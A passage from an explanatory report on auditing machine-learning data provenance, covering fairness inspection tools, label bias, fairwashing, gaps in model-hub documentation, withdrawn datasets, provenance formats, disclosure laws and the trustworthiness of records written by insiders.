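             √[(0.200 × 0.800 + 0.148 × 0.852) / 2]
```

Ellen and colleagues suggest that anything above 0.1 may be meaningful. Since reasonable thresholds give different results for the same filter, a record should include the counts, not just whether a check passed.

The evidence that mlinspect helps people is encouraging but limited. Grafberger, Groth and colleagues recruited six experienced users from their own professional networks, showed them the library and gave them two scripts containing three planted faults in total. All six finished within half an hour and estimated the work would have taken longer by hand. But nobody did the task without mlinspect for comparison, and the participants knew there were faults to find.

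The participants also noticed gaps. The library compares each step only with the one before, so it can miss a gradual decline. Three filters that each cut a group's share by a fifth would reduce it from 20 to about 10 per cent without triggering a warning. The library also doesn't test whether the data were skewed to begin with, and it skips any operation it doesn't recognise. If the contractor had deleted the rows by hand in a spreadsheet, there would be no script to inspect. Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *mlinspect* that nobody can fully automate bias detection.

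Later tools address some of these limitations. The *mlwhatif* library (Grafberger, Guha and colleagues, 2023) reruns a script with one step changed and compares the results. An auditor could use it to fill in the missing fields instead of deleting the rows, retrain the model and see whether group B's false-negative rate falls. That would test whether the filter caused the gap, whereas mlinspect shows only that the filter changed the data. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (Grafberger, 2024) also proposes "shadow pipelines", hidden variants of a script that would run while the developer works and look for problems that span several steps.

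All these tools need the original data and the script, so an outside auditor can use them only if the contractor kept both and is willing to share them. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a way to store the links between each step's input and output rows for later querying.

### Labels and people who were never sampled

Inspection software starts with the first table the script loads, so it can't recover earlier decisions unless people wrote them down.

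Some of those decisions concern labels, the answers a model learns to predict. In the script from *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, a patient counts as high-risk if they have had more than 1.2 times the average number of complications for their age group. If the average were 5 for people in their sixties and 2 for people in their twenties, a patient with 4 complications would be high-risk at 25 but not at 65. The code records that rule, but when doctors assign labels by judgement, the finished dataset contains only a yes or no for each patient, so an auditor can't tell from it who the doctors were or what instructions they had.

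Bad labels can also hide a gap in error rates. Suppose that 300 patients in group B are ill but their doctors have diagnosed only 200, perhaps because they ordered fewer tests. The model flags 160 of the diagnosed patients and none of the other 100. An auditor who relies on the diagnoses calculates a false-negative rate of 40 out of 200, or 20 per cent, the same as group A's in the earlier table. The true rate is 140 out of 300, or about 47 per cent. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, warn that fairness measures calculated on biased data must be assumed to be biased too. If the record showed who made the diagnoses and which patients they tested, the auditor would at least have reason to distrust the 20 per cent figure.

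People who were never sampled are even harder to notice, because they don't have so much as a row with a missing value. Ellen and colleagues cite an analysis of 309 clinical trials on thyroid cancer, 7.4 per cent of which excluded patients because of the language they spoke. A dataset from such a trial might have no column for language, since everyone in it spoke the required one. An auditor would need the trial's eligibility rules to spot the exclusion. For the hospital network's data, the auditor would need a list of the clinics that contributed records, the period they covered, and the kinds of patients they did not treat or whose records they left out.

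### Fairwashing

Measuring fairness from outputs works only if the outputs come from the model that people use. In fairwashing, a developer shows auditors a fairer stand-in for the real model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses the case where a company takes its real model's answers and changes only as many as it must to make them look fair.

A vendor may not have to change many of its model's answers to pass a fairness audit. Suppose the model selects a clinic's patients for a follow-up programme, and offers places to 500 of 1,000 patients in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B. Group B's selection rate is 0.6 times group A's. If the auditor requires a ratio of at least 0.8, the vendor can pass by changing 100 refusals in group B to offers, which is 5 per cent of all the answers. The clinic's patients would still get the original decisions after the audit.

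Auditors have some defences that don't depend on records. They can use what they already know, such as data similar to the company's, to judge which answers an honest model could plausibly give. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* explains that this exposes a manipulation only if the altered answers fall outside that range. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing the audit answers with the company's decisions obtained from a second source. This should work best when the company can't alter that source too.

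A provenance record allows a more direct check, in which the clinic compares the hash of the model it runs with the hash the auditor recorded for the model that passed. The record also has to cover the settings, because many models produce a score that a separate cutoff turns into a decision, and a vendor could change the cutoff without changing the weights. If the clinic runs a quantized copy, the auditor should test that copy.

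A clinic that uses the model over the internet has no model file to hash. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Arc that could help. After training, Arc creates a short cryptographic receipt that ties the model to its training data. With each prediction, the client gets a receipt that also covers the input and the prediction. If the client later requests an audit, the participants must supply data and a model that match the receipt. They can carry out the audit jointly on several computers without revealing the data or the model to one another.

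Arc's guarantees hold only if at least one of those computers follows the protocol and the vendor adopted the system before the predictions in question were made. Another approach uses special hardware to prove which model an auditor evaluated.

### Sensitive data and rival definitions

Every calculation in this section requires someone to know which group each patient belongs to. Privacy law may restrict that information, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does for ethnic origin. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) observes that making a system auditable usually reduces privacy somewhat, and that efforts against discrimination can leak personal data. A detailed history could increase the risk of a leak if every handler kept a copy of each patient's ethnicity.

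A record can often avoid this by storing totals. Reporting that cleaning reduced group B from 20,000 patients to 13,600 reveals nothing about any individual patient, although totals for very small groups might. Someone still has to collect the information. At Columbia University's medical centre, one of the sites in Acitores Cortina and colleagues' study, race was unknown for 60 per cent of patients. *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* found at least one recorded ethnicity for 83.3 per cent of people in England's primary care data, and for 93.9 per cent after linking those data to hospital records. The people without one were younger, more often male and had fewer other illnesses, so an auditor who left them out would also be applying a filter. Not collecting ethnicity protects patients' privacy, but the contractor's rule would still delete just as many of group B's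 records, without anyone counting them.

**A complete history does not show which measure of fairness is right.** *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) calls a global consensus on what is fair unlikely. In the first table above, the model would have to flag at least 240 patients in group B to bring that group's false-negative rate down to 20 per cent. The two groups' selection rates would then differ unless the model also flagged 40 more healthy patients in group A.

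Iritie and Lenders (2024), in *From Laws to Algorithms*, argue that developers should not choose a fairness measure arbitrarily. They discuss a proposal to make conditional demographic parity the legal standard. This measure compares groups' selection rates among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as how ill they are, but someone has to decide which respects are legitimate. Leininger and colleagues suggest that different measures should agree when calculated on unbiased data representing a "fair world". Deciding what a fair world would look like also requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from a provenance record.

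The history can still affect which measure makes sense. In the first table, 30 per cent of group B and 20 per cent of group A are ill. If the record shows that doctors tested both groups equally thoroughly, the difference is probably real, and equal selection rates would leave more of group B's ill patients without care. If doctors tested group B much more often, some of the difference may come from illnesses they missed in group A. The false-negative rates would then be unreliable, and the auditor would need better diagnoses before comparing them.

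## Why the history is scattered across organisations

Each organisation keeps the part of the history that it produced, but an auditor needs several parts to answer most questions. The contractor has the counts that would show where group B's patients went, the vendor has the training settings, and the maker of the base model has the list of what went into it. The clinic may have none of these records.

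### Completeness depends on the question

A provenance record is complete for a particular question if it contains every fact needed to answer that question. The same record can be complete for one question and have nothing on another. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, gives a formal version of this idea. A claim requires a certain set of properties, and the evidence is sufficient only if trusted sources establish all of them and nothing in the evidence contradicts the claim:

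```
properties the claim requires  ⊆  properties that trusted sources establish
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. By this definition, a bill of materials that only lists a system's components can't establish that the system meets its requirements, however long the list is.

In the hospital example, five organisations handled the data or the model: the hospital network, the contractor, the maker of the base model, the vendor and the clinic. Suppose that each passes on a full record of its own part 80 per cent of the time, and that one organisation's lapses have nothing to do with another's. All five parts would then be available 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the time, or about 33 per cent. Some questions need fewer parts:

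| Question | Whose records the auditor needs | Chance of having them all |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cleaning remove more of one group than another? | Contractor | 80% |
| Is the clinic's model the one that passed the tests? | Vendor, clinic | 64% |
| Did the vendor train on the data that the hospital network collected? | Hospital network, contractor, vendor | 51% |
| Who could have altered the data or the model at any point? | All five | 33% |

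The 80 per cent figure is invented, and real lapses are probably related. If careful organisations tend to work with one another, more than 33 per cent of chains will be complete, up to a maximum of 80 per cent. If the lapses never coincide, there may be no complete chains.

Many real chains are longer. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand. They recorded 1,161 artifacts, including datasets, models and websites, and 2,778 dependencies between them. Some ancestors were nine steps from the finished model. The map of one unusually open family, OLMo 3, has 681 artifacts. Even if each of those had a 99 per cent chance of a full record, the chance that all of them did would be about 0.1 per cent. An auditor therefore has to decide which question to answer and how far back to trace the model's ancestry to answer it. Hong and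 colleagues stopped whenever they reached a website, an online AI service or another large general-purpose model.

Some ancestors are easy to overlook. The team distinguished 13 ways in which one artifact can influence another, including using a model to label data, filter it or grade another model's answers. A developer can lose track of such an influence even within one company. Hong and colleagues found in the technical report on Claude 4 that Anthropic had accidentally trained an early version on false statements generated by Claude 3, which the early version then repeated.

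### Missing records on model hubs

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning, concentrating on their licences. More than 70 per cent of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licences the team checked, 66 per cent were listed under a different category of use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one.

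The team reduced the share of unspecified licences to 30 per cent by searching papers, code and web pages. So in many cases somebody had recorded the licence, but it had not been passed on with the data.

Researchers have since measured how much developers disclose about their models on Hugging Face. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covered nearly every model on the site. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered only models with more than 100 downloads. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) counted links to GitHub, where developers often keep their code. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models.

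| Source | Models | What the researchers looked for | Share of models with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study cited in *When Models Meet Users* | 159,000 | Training datasets | 14% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 1,922,385 | Training datasets | 7.1% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 1,922,385 | Base model | 29.6% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 | Training datasets | 39.4% |
| *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* | 388,444 | Link to GitHub | 8.3% |

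The samples are too different to show a trend, but they suggest that developers document widely used models better than obscure ones. Even 39 per cent is generous, because it counts any model whose documentation names at least one dataset, even if it leaves out others.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives a better measure of the trend. Hired annotators examined the most downloaded models of every week since June 2020. Models whose developers disclosed available training data made up 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025.

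Some missing lineage is easy to recover. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a search for each model's parent in its configuration file, then in its model card if the file had no usable entry. The search found a name for 93.46 per cent of the models in the study. Common training software writes the configuration entry automatically, which may be why it is present much more often than a declared base model. However, the name is only a candidate parent, and it doesn't identify the training data. If there is no name, researchers can sometimes infer a parent from the weights.

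Records also disappear as artifacts pass from one handler to the next. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites a study of 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, 62.3 per cent of which included at least one artifact with no declared licence. Jewitt and colleagues tracked copyright notices, which permissive licences require people to keep when they redistribute a work. They started with the few datasets and models that had both a full licence and a notice. Only 16 of 58 models trained on these datasets (28 per cent) kept the dataset's notice, and only 121 of 2,104 uses of these models in applications (6 per cent) kept the model's notice.

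If those two rates were independent, about 1.6 per cent of applications would keep both a dataset's notice and a model's. Jewitt and colleagues found 27 applications that could have kept both, and 12 of them did. The sample is small, but it suggests that careful handlers tend to be found together, in which case multiplying the two rates gives too low a figure.

Few people trace a model's history far back. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. About 28 per cent of the publishers and 31 per cent of the users said they traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and people who care about documentation may have been more likely to answer, so the true figures could be lower.

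### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Missing lineage is a particular problem when someone withdraws a faulty dataset. The creators of DukeMTMC, a collection of surveillance footage of people at Duke University, took it offline in June 2019, but *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) notes that people could still download it and its derivatives. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) summarises a study of DukeMTMC and two other withdrawn image datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images. All three remained available on file-sharing sites and inside other datasets, and researchers used them in hundreds of papers after the withdrawals.

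*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls these "zombie datasets". Some remain in use in altered form. During the pandemic, people added masks to the faces in withdrawn datasets to improve face recognition. The derived versions lost the originals' documentation, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022).

Withdrawing a dataset seems to reduce its open use. After MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn, researchers found 21 GitHub projects that still used it. By December 2022 there were four, according to *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023). But such a count can miss private projects and copies under other names.

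The developers of LAION-5B, a list of web images with captions, withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found that it included child sexual abuse material. They released a version without the links to that material in August 2024 (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025). By then companies had trained commercial models on the original, although the developers had advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation. Correcting a dataset does not change models already trained on it, so an auditor needs to know which version a developer used.

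*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that there is no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset, and that creators who withdraw one often neither explain why nor tell people to stop using it. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of real and faked recordings of people, describes a more careful plan. Its makers will keep a list of everyone who receives the data and number each release. If a participant withdraws, they will tell the recipients, whose contracts require them to delete that person's recordings. They acknowledge that they cannot recall copies, and the list is useful only as long as recipients obey the ban on sharing the data.

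### Why the parts stay separate

**Tools record different things in different places.** Jewitt and colleagues found a full licence and a copyright notice in 74.2 per cent of permissively licensed applications on GitHub, but in only 2.3 per cent of datasets and 3.2 per cent of models on Hugging Face. They suggest that the design of the sites contributes to this. GitHub users customarily put the licence in its own file, while Hugging Face users choose a label for the model's page. The large AI companies also document their systems in different formats. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprints of Trust* that OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" and Google publishes model cards. Anyone comparing these documents has to read each one, because they have no common structure for software to search.

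**Artifacts have no shared identifiers.** Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different references to training datasets from model pages and could match only 10,193 to a dataset. Many references were incomplete, and some omitted the publishing organisation's name. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) describes dataset pages where the creators wrote only that the data is "based on" another dataset, without explaining what they did to it. Even a correct name can be ambiguous. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* mentions a dataset that people had used for years before anyone noticed that several versions with different measurements were in circulation. A hash would distinguish the versions, but it wouldn't show that one came from another.

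**Developers want to protect trade secrets.** The choice and preparation of training data affect how good a model is, and a competitor could copy both from a detailed record. OpenAI published the composition of the training data for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4, according to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act*.

**Some of the history is personal data.** The contractor's fullest record of its cleaning would include the 8,000 deleted patient records, which it may have no right to give to the vendor. Replacing each record with a hash might not solve the problem, because if a record has only a few fields, someone could hash all the likely combinations and look for a match. Deletion requests also remove history. When a participant withdraws from BabelFake, its makers will delete that person's recordings, the related information and every fake made from the recordings.

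People whose data end up in a dataset can find that nobody accepts responsibility. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B. One of the dataset's authors replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because LAION only listed their addresses.

**Developers fear copyright claims.** A detailed list of sources could help an author or publisher sue. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues gave this as one reason developers had stopped acknowledging their sources, along with the effort of doing so for very large collections. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* also attributes growing secrecy to competition and a wish to avoid liability. Leaving out a source can also create legal risk for others, because a company that builds on the model cannot know whether it has permission.

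**Publishers have little financial incentive to keep good records.** They do the work, and other people get most of the benefit. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, publishers blamed incomplete documentation partly on lack of time. They thought tools that make releases easier would help most, while users prioritised better documentation and dependency information. Kaggle, which hosted the medical datasets of unknown origin, leaves the description to whoever uploads the data. Lack of money doesn't fully explain the gaps, however. Jewitt and colleagues checked 462 artifacts from 15 prominent organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, and only seven had both a full licence and a copyright notice.

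Reconstructing the record later also takes a lot of work. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes tracing training datasets back to their original sources as "labor-intensive", partly because some datasets reuse others without attribution. *OpenDataArena* (2025) proposes having AI agents do much of this work and people check the result. Agents may make the search easier, but they can't find information that nobody published.

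### Shared formats

A shared format can help with incompatible tools and missing identifiers, though it gives nobody a reason to reveal a secret. The main candidates cover different parts of the history:

| Format | What it captures | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX | Components, licences and dependencies of software, and now of models and datasets | How the makers carried out each step; in version 2.3, a signature |
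| CycloneDX | A model's identity, licence, datasets, settings and known limitations | Whether the entries are true or informative |
| Data and Trust Alliance standards | A dataset's source, date, legal rights, privacy protections and intended uses | What happened during training |
| C2PA manifests | Signed hashes of a model and the artifacts that went into it | The reasons for each choice |
| Apache Sourcelume | The origin, handlers and licence of each dataset, and its share of a model's training data | Whether the entries are true |

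SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for software bills of materials. The Linux Foundation, which oversees SPDX, has proposed a bill of materials for AI, but Hong and colleagues note that it tracks only direct dependencies. A bill for the clinic's model could therefore list the base model but not the datasets used to train it. To identify those datasets, an auditor would need the base model's own bill, if its maker had written one.

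The Data and Trust Alliance is a group of large companies that includes IBM, Pfizer and Mastercard. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the members reduced 53 candidate standards to eight. Each dataset would carry a label, and someone who combined several datasets would keep all their labels. In the hospital example, the label on the 92,000 records could show that the network collected them for treatment and whether it allowed other uses.

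Michael Meehan, a lawyer at one of the member companies, gives the example of Everalbum, a photo app company that trained a face recognition system on its users' pictures. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to delete its algorithms, partly because it could not show in which states it had obtained valid consent. Meehan argues that a company with labelled data could identify the pictures it had permission to use and perhaps avoid such an order. He also says that many companies have not mapped their data, so labelling would have to start with an inventory.

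C2PA, best known for provenance labels on images and video, extends its method to models in *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. As in the Microsoft design, each signed manifest contains hashes and points back to the artifacts used, which C2PA calls "ingredients". If every handler provided a manifest, an auditor could follow the chain from the vendor's model to the original 100,000 records. But the chain could still lack the contractor's rule for choosing which records to delete.

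C2PA manifests can also protect files in other formats. According to the guidance, SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker could change one along with the hashes inside it. The guidance suggests enclosing the file in a signed manifest. It does not yet explain how to record ensembles, in which several models work together.

Apache Sourcelume is the newest of these projects. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, November 2026) describes its two kinds of record. One gives a dataset's origin, handlers and licence. The other lists the datasets behind a model by permanent identifier, with the amount of text each contributed. The developer must mark this list as complete, partial or undisclosed. This helps auditors, because an empty field in most other records could mean that there was nothing to report, someone forgot or the developer refused to answer. Sourcelume doesn't check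 the answer, so a developer could mark a partial list as complete.

There is little evidence that developers use any of these formats widely for AI. Ajibode and colleagues write that bills of materials for AI are not yet adopted on a large scale. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, of the software company Red Hat, reported in 2025 that work on a standard, machine-readable format for data provenance was unfinished. Nierbeck and Goodyear name one public collection on which the Sourcelume team has tried its dataset records, a Danish-led training corpus called DFM Mímir.

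Erfan and colleagues provide the best evidence of how completely people could fill in such a format today. They used a program to read the Hugging Face page of each of the 97,940 models and create a CycloneDX bill of materials from it. On the program's own scale of 0 to 100, the average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Every bill had the fields that the format requires, such as a serial number, which the program can supply itself. About 73 per cent had a licence, 25 per cent had training settings and 17 per cent had technical limitations. Nearly all had a description, but it was more than a placeholder in only 211 bills (0.22 per cent).

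The program probably caused some of these gaps. Several fields, including the model's intended use and information about its training, were empty in all 97,940 bills, although model cards often cover both. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the program extracts information may affect which fields appear. The study therefore shows how little a typical tool can collect automatically, but developers may have published more.

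Models with a link to a research paper were better documented. About 65 per cent of them also named a dataset, compared with 35 per cent of the others. A licence was a less reliable sign of good documentation. Among models with neither a paper nor a named dataset, those with a licence were more likely to list technical limitations than those without (9 per cent against 3). Among models with both a paper and a named dataset, those with a licence were less likely to do so (37 per cent against 84). So an auditor can't assume that a model with a licence has good records of other kinds.

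### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes different duties on providers of high-risk systems and providers of general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those the Act singles out for their possible effects on people's health, safety or rights, such as software for choosing job applicants. Article 10 requires their providers to follow set practices for managing training, validation and test data, including where the data came from, how it was cleaned and labelled, and what gaps it has. Providers must record much of this in the technical documentation described in Annex IV. They have to prepare this documentation before selling the system and show it to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it.

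Article 25 of the Act also addresses the scattering of records by requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information the provider needs. In the hospital example, the vendor could use such an agreement to obtain the contractor's cleaning rule. But the duty doesn't apply to people who release components publicly under free and open-source licences, unless the component is a general-purpose model. An auditor could therefore still find gaps where a provider relied on an open-source dataset.

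These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which would probably include the clinic's model if it counts as a medical device.

Providers of general-purpose models have their own duties under Article 53, which the European Commission began to enforce on 2 August 2026. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give certain information to companies that build on the model, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but must still publish the summary.

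California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), these include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned the data, and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material.

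Early compliance has been vague, according to Orr. OpenAI's disclosure under the California law lists its data sources as the public internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human labellers and users. An auditor could not tell from this list whether OpenAI had used LAION-5B or trained on the questions in a particular benchmark. Orr describes only this disclosure in detail, so it is unclear how many companies have been more specific.

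xAI has challenged the California law in court, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and to speak against its will, in violation of the First. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, which supports the law, warns that any transparency rules Congress passes would probably face the same challenge.

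Even full compliance might achieve less than lawmakers hope. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare these disclosures with nutrition labels on food. They argue that a law can require information that doesn't serve its purpose, that authorities can fail to enforce it, and that publishing the information may not change what developers or the public do. In the hospital example, the vendor could truthfully say it trained on "patient records", but this would not help an auditor who wants to know about the 8,000 deleted ones.

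### What a list of contents leaves out

Orr's more fundamental criticism of the disclosure laws is that a list of what a dataset contains doesn't explain why its creators included those things, and people who object to the data need to know the reasons to challenge them. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers to collect training data, but outsiders don't know how those crawlers select pages to visit. Research on other crawlers suggests that the selection can favour older, well-connected English-language sites. A developer could truthfully disclose "public web pages" without revealing how its crawler selected them or which kinds of site it favoured.

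Orr also argues that documentation written afterwards makes the process look tidier than it was. *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) draws on interviews with dataset creators and reports that their work was messy. If a contractor tried four cleaning rules and kept the one that left the most convenient file, the final documentation might present that rule as the original plan. Notes made at the time would be better evidence, so an auditor should check the dates on any notes.

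Orr is right that a list of contents can't show whether a decision was reasonable, but some audit questions need only the list. A precise list would show whether a model's training data included a withdrawn dataset or a benchmark, even if nobody explained why. OpenAI's California disclosure is too general to answer those questions, though a stricter law could require more detail. Orr's criticism is strongest for fairness audits, where an auditor often needs to know who chose a filter or a label and what alternatives they considered.

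### Secrecy and disclosure to auditors

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some of this information secret. A company may spend heavily on finding, filtering and combining data, and competitors could copy the result for free if it had to publish the details. Publication could also help attackers. Carlini and colleagues were able to buy lapsed web domains that had hosted images in datasets because the lists of image addresses were public. And some of the most useful records, such as the contractor's deleted rows, contain information about patients.

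These arguments for secrecy are stronger for some details than for others. The exact proportions of a training mixture may be a valuable secret, but the fact that it includes a well-known public dataset is probably less useful to a competitor. The wish to avoid copyright claims is a weaker reason, because secrecy would protect a company even when the claims were justified.

A middle course is to show the full record to auditors and publish only their conclusions, as in the confidential reviews that *Beyond survivorship bias* proposes. The AI Act already treats technical documentation in a similar way, since the authorities can see it and the public can't. In the hospital example, it might work like this:

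1. The auditor writes down the questions and works out which facts each one needs.
2. Each of the five organisations shows its records to the auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The contractor shows the deleted rows on its own computers, so that no patient data leaves the building.
3. The auditor joins the records by comparing hashes. The hash of the file that the contractor delivered should match the hash of the file that the vendor used for training.
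4. The auditor publishes the answers, along with any questions that the records were too incomplete to answer.

The vendor never sees the deleted patient records, and the clinic doesn't see the vendor's settings. The auditor needs only the records relevant to each question, so the maker of the base model might not have to reveal its whole training mixture.

This arrangement requires the public to trust the auditor, who may depend on the audited company for future work. Authors would find out whether a developer used their books only if the auditor had looked into it. If a company released a base model on a hub and has no contract with anyone in the chain, a clinic's auditor also has no automatic right to that company's records. Unless a law or a contract gives the auditor access, they can only report that the records were unavailable.

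Confidential records are also difficult to search after an attack on a base model, because an auditor who has seen one chain knows nothing about the base model's other descendants. To make searching easier, organisations could publish the hashes of their models and the links between them, for instance in a shared ledger, while keeping the contents of the datasets private. A hash of a large file reveals almost nothing to someone who doesn't already have the file. But the links would reveal who builds on whose models, which some companies also consider secret.

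## Why records written by insiders are hard to trust

Even if all five organisations hand over everything they have, the auditor still has to decide whether to believe it, because nearly every entry comes from someone whose own work is being audited.

### Four ways a record can fail

People who call a record "trustworthy" may mean any of four things. A record is authentic if the person named as its author made it. It has integrity if nobody has changed it since. It is complete if it includes everything that matters to the auditor's question, and accurate if it was true when its author made it.

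Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. In the hospital example, the contractor's entry should state that it deleted 8,000 records with a missing field, 6,400 of them from group B. It could go wrong in these ways:

| What fails | What happened |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | The contractor never wrote an entry. A data manager at the hospital network worked out the rule correctly and wrote one in the contractor's name. |
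| Integrity | The contractor gave the right figures. A year later, someone at the vendor changed 6,400 to 1,600. |
| Completeness | The contractor described the deletion correctly but did not mention that it had also changed 500 diagnoses. |
| Accuracy | The contractor signed an entry stating that the 8,000 deleted records were duplicates. |

The data manager's entry is accurate, but the contractor never vouched for it and could later deny what it says. The entry about duplicates could be an honest mistake, since an employee may have run the wrong version of a script without noticing.

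A digital signature lets an auditor check only an entry's authenticity and integrity. To check whether the entry is complete and accurate, the auditor needs something to compare it with, such as the original 100,000 records.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the artifacts, the systems that hold them or the records about them. An outsider who steals a password can do the same damage, but an insider doesn't have to break in, and their sabotage can look like ordinary work.

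An engineer at a vendor may be able to change both a training script and the log it produces. A contractor can leave a step out of its records or invent one, such as by claiming that a radiologist gave every scan a second reading when that radiologist never saw the scans. Both write their own entries, so they can falsify the history as they record it, without having to alter it later.

A cloud operator rents computers to the vendor for training. Its staff may know nothing about the model, but they control the disks and the clocks, so they could delete records or back-date them. An administrator of a model hub could replace both a file and the hash displayed beside it. The administrator could also show the clinic's auditor a version of a page that lists one base model, and show the vendor a version that lists another. Each version would look consistent, so the auditor and the vendor would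 discover the difference only by comparing the two.

The company as a whole is the hardest insider to guard against, and rules meant to stop a rogue employee do little to protect outsiders from it. If the vendor's managers want the file to show three discarded candidate models instead of forty, they can give orders to the engineers, the department that keeps the logs and the internal auditors.

### Why the author's word is not enough

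The people who carry out a step are usually best placed to record it. For example, a contractor who processes patient records knows more than anyone else about what was done to them. But the contractor also wants to be paid, and may gain from an entry that makes careless work look careful. The entry alone therefore cannot establish that the contractor did the work properly.

This doesn't mean that most records are false. It means that an auditor should ask how likely a dishonest author would be to write the same thing. Suppose that contractors break the agreed cleaning rule 5 per cent of the time, and that those who keep to it always record that they did. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a contractor broke the rule despite an entry saying "we followed the rule":

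| Share of rule-breakers who write "we followed the rule" | Chance that the contractor broke it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

An auditor learns nothing from a reassuring entry if every rule-breaker writes it too. The entry is informative only when a false one is difficult or risky to write, for instance because a contractor hired to clean a dataset knows that someone will repeat the cleaning on the original data.

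### Secure provenance before machine learning

Computer scientists worked on this problem before it arose for models. *The Case of the Fake Picasso* (Hasan, Sion and Winslett, 2009) observed that others had studied how to collect, store and search provenance records but not how to stop people from forging them. It defined an adversary as anyone, inside or outside an organisation, who has access to a document's history and wants to change it undetected for personal benefit. It also assumed that all users fully control their own computers, as the contractor and the vendor roughly do.

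Hasan and colleagues give an example from a real medical lawsuit, with the names changed. A doctor sent a patient, Alice, to Dr Mallory for tests. Mallory misread the results, another doctor treated Alice based on that misreading, and her health suffered. She sued the two doctors who had relied on Mallory, and their expert used the history of her medical records to trace the mistake to him. Hasan and colleagues wanted a system that would prevent Mallory from secretly correcting his diagnosis afterwards and prevent the other two doctors from framing him if he was innocent.

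Mallory had no obvious reason to falsify his diagnosis when he wrote it, because the lawsuit came later. If nobody can change an entry after it is made, entries that predate the motive are good evidence. The paper also has a harder example, in which a farmer wants to hide that a sick cow once lived at his feed lot. If he knows from the beginning that the cow is sick, he may never write the entry, so preventing later changes doesn't help. A contractor who learns a year later that its rule harmed group B is in Mallory's position, but one who knows at the time that it is skipping steps it should take may, like the farmer, leave that out of the record.

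Hasan and colleagues concentrated on preventing people from changing provenance records after they are written. Their definition of integrity, that adversaries can neither forge nor alter entries, also covers what this section calls authenticity. They listed completeness as a goal too, but left to future work how to ensure that every action is recorded. A recording program cannot record actions outside what it monitors, and someone who controls the computer can subvert the program. A person can also memorise part of a document and retype it, producing a copy with no record of where the text came from.

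Accuracy is not among the goals they listed, but their system can store changes in enough detail for an auditor to check whether a file's contents match its declared history. This check would expose some false entries, such as a claim that the contractor had removed only duplicates, but it would not reveal an invented reason for the removal.

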